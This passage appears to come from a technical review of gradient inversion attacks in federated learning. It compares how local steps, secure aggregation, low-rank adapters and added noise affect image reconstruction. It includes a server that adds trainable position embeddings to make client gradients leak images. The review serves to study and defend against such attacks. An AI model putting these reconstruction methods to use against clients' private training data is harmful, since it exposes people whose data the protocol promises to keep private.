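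|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100 | pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100 | generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

All four attacks failed by the fourth step. Du and colleagues support the result with a formula for the error of an attacker who treats the whole update as one gradient. The formula's denominator is zero at a margin of about 1.28, the same margin at which the two rescaled twins of a two-class network merge. The formula does not limit other attackers, since the ratio in the first layer can remain exact throughout.

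In a second experiment, the client made one pass through its data in mini-batches of four CIFAR-10 images. With ten mini-batches, the pixel attack scored 0.143 when it knew the client's settings and 0.145 when it did not. Du and colleagues conclude that more local updates make reconstruction fail. But ten mini-batches also contain 40 images instead of four, so this test does not separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of extra data.

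*Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports that imitating the client's steps helps the attacker. One of its attacks on vision transformers searches an image generator. On clients with 16 CIFAR-10 images, this attack's PSNR was 2.3 to 2.8 higher when the attacker simulated several local steps instead of one.

### Sums over clients

Secure aggregation hides each client's update and reveals only the sum. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have gradient entries of 0.3 and 0.5 and a shared mask of 7.1, they send 7.4 and −6.6. The server can recover only the sum of the original entries, 0.8.

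With FedSGD, if the clients weight their gradients by the number of examples, this sum is, up to a known factor, the gradient of one large batch that contains every client's examples, so all the results for large batches apply to it. With the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues, which has 200 first-layer neurons, one client's batch of 32 images has no obvious substitutes. If ten such clients pool their gradients, the batch has 320 images and 70,080 free directions. Even a unique solution would identify the images but not which client each one came from.

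The experiments in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* allow a comparison between the effects of pooling and local steps. Each is an attack on CIFAR-10 images that uses the generator and extra position information from the model. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is 1 for identical images.

| Images in the update | How the clients produced it | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one client, one step | 0.628 | 0.042 |
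| 4 | four clients with one image each, secure aggregation | 0.593 | 0.046 |
| 16 | one client, one step | 0.244 | 0.103 |
| 16 | four clients with four images each, secure aggregation | 0.247 | 0.100 |
| 16 | one client, two to eight local steps | 0.220 to 0.237 | 0.100 to 0.106 |

The scores depended almost entirely on the number of images. Secure aggregation gave about the same protection as a single client with a batch of the combined size, and the local steps added hardly any more. But at 16 images the PSNR was only 13 to 14, little better than a blank image, so the local steps could not have made the reconstructions much worse.

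Other clients can be attackers as well as the server. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes that they receive the combined model and can try to invert it, although such attacks get much weaker as the number of clients and the batch size grow. Someone who follows the combined model over many rounds can also learn when examples with a certain property first appear in the training data.

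### Low-rank adapters and other partial gradients

Leaving out gradient entries can only increase the number of inputs that match the gradient, but it can make the search for the training data easier. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier built from blocks of parallel filters, using only the gradient of its first block, which has 2.27 per cent of the parameters. The LPIPS improved from 0.205 with the full gradient to 0.088. For Inception V3, a later network in the same family, it improved from 0.267 to 0.086 using 1.14 per cent of the parameters.

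Low-rank adaptation also removes information. The client trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to a fixed pretrained weight matrix W. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the client sends GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. In GAᵀ, each input x to the layer appears only as Ax, a list of r numbers, where r is the rank. Training usually starts with B = 0, which makes BᵀG zero, so half of the entries sent in the first round are zero. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, starting B at random values instead raised the PSNR of the generator attack from 13.5 to 15.8.

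The paper attributes the ambiguity in this setting to the smaller number of gradient entries, but a shortage of equations cannot explain why attacks on single images fail. A small vision transformer adapted at rank 128 still exposes about 3.5 million entries, compared with 21 million under full training, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values.

The paper also measures the effective rank of the Jacobian, which counts how many input directions account for most of the change in the gradient. Squared singular values of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an effective rank of about 1.1, even though the true rank is 3. A low effective rank makes recovery unstable but does not imply that several inputs share a gradient. Attacks from different starting points produced different images, many with the patches in the wrong places. Their gradients were nearly identical but, as in the experiment by Lu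 and colleagues, did not match exactly.

Patches come out scrambled because the adapter gradients add up contributions from all patches, while the position embeddings, which would distinguish them, are usually frozen. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* therefore has the server add a trainable position embedding to every transformer layer, since the derivative for each patch's embedding belongs to that patch alone. The paper describes this server as merely curious, because it announces the architecture before training and the change does not reduce accuracy (97.8 per cent with it, 97.7 without). But the server is active, because it has altered the model to make it leak more, and clients could see the extra embeddings.

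| Attack on one CIFAR-10 image at rank 128 | PSNR, standard model | PSNR, with the added embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL (pixels) | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| GradViT (pixels) | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Generator | 15.8 | 25.9 |

The generator attack uses the same image prior in both columns, so its gain of 10.1 comes from the additional gradient entries. The gain was slightly larger at rank 16 (10.7). The pixel attacks gained little or nothing from the same entries, which suggests that their search failed. The generator attack's PSNR fell to 21.0 for batches of four and 11.8 for batches of 32.

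Noise also stopped the generator attack on the altered model. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each gradient entry reduced the SSIM from 0.79 to 0.31, and a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03. Clipping the gradient to a length of 4 left the SSIM at 0.77.
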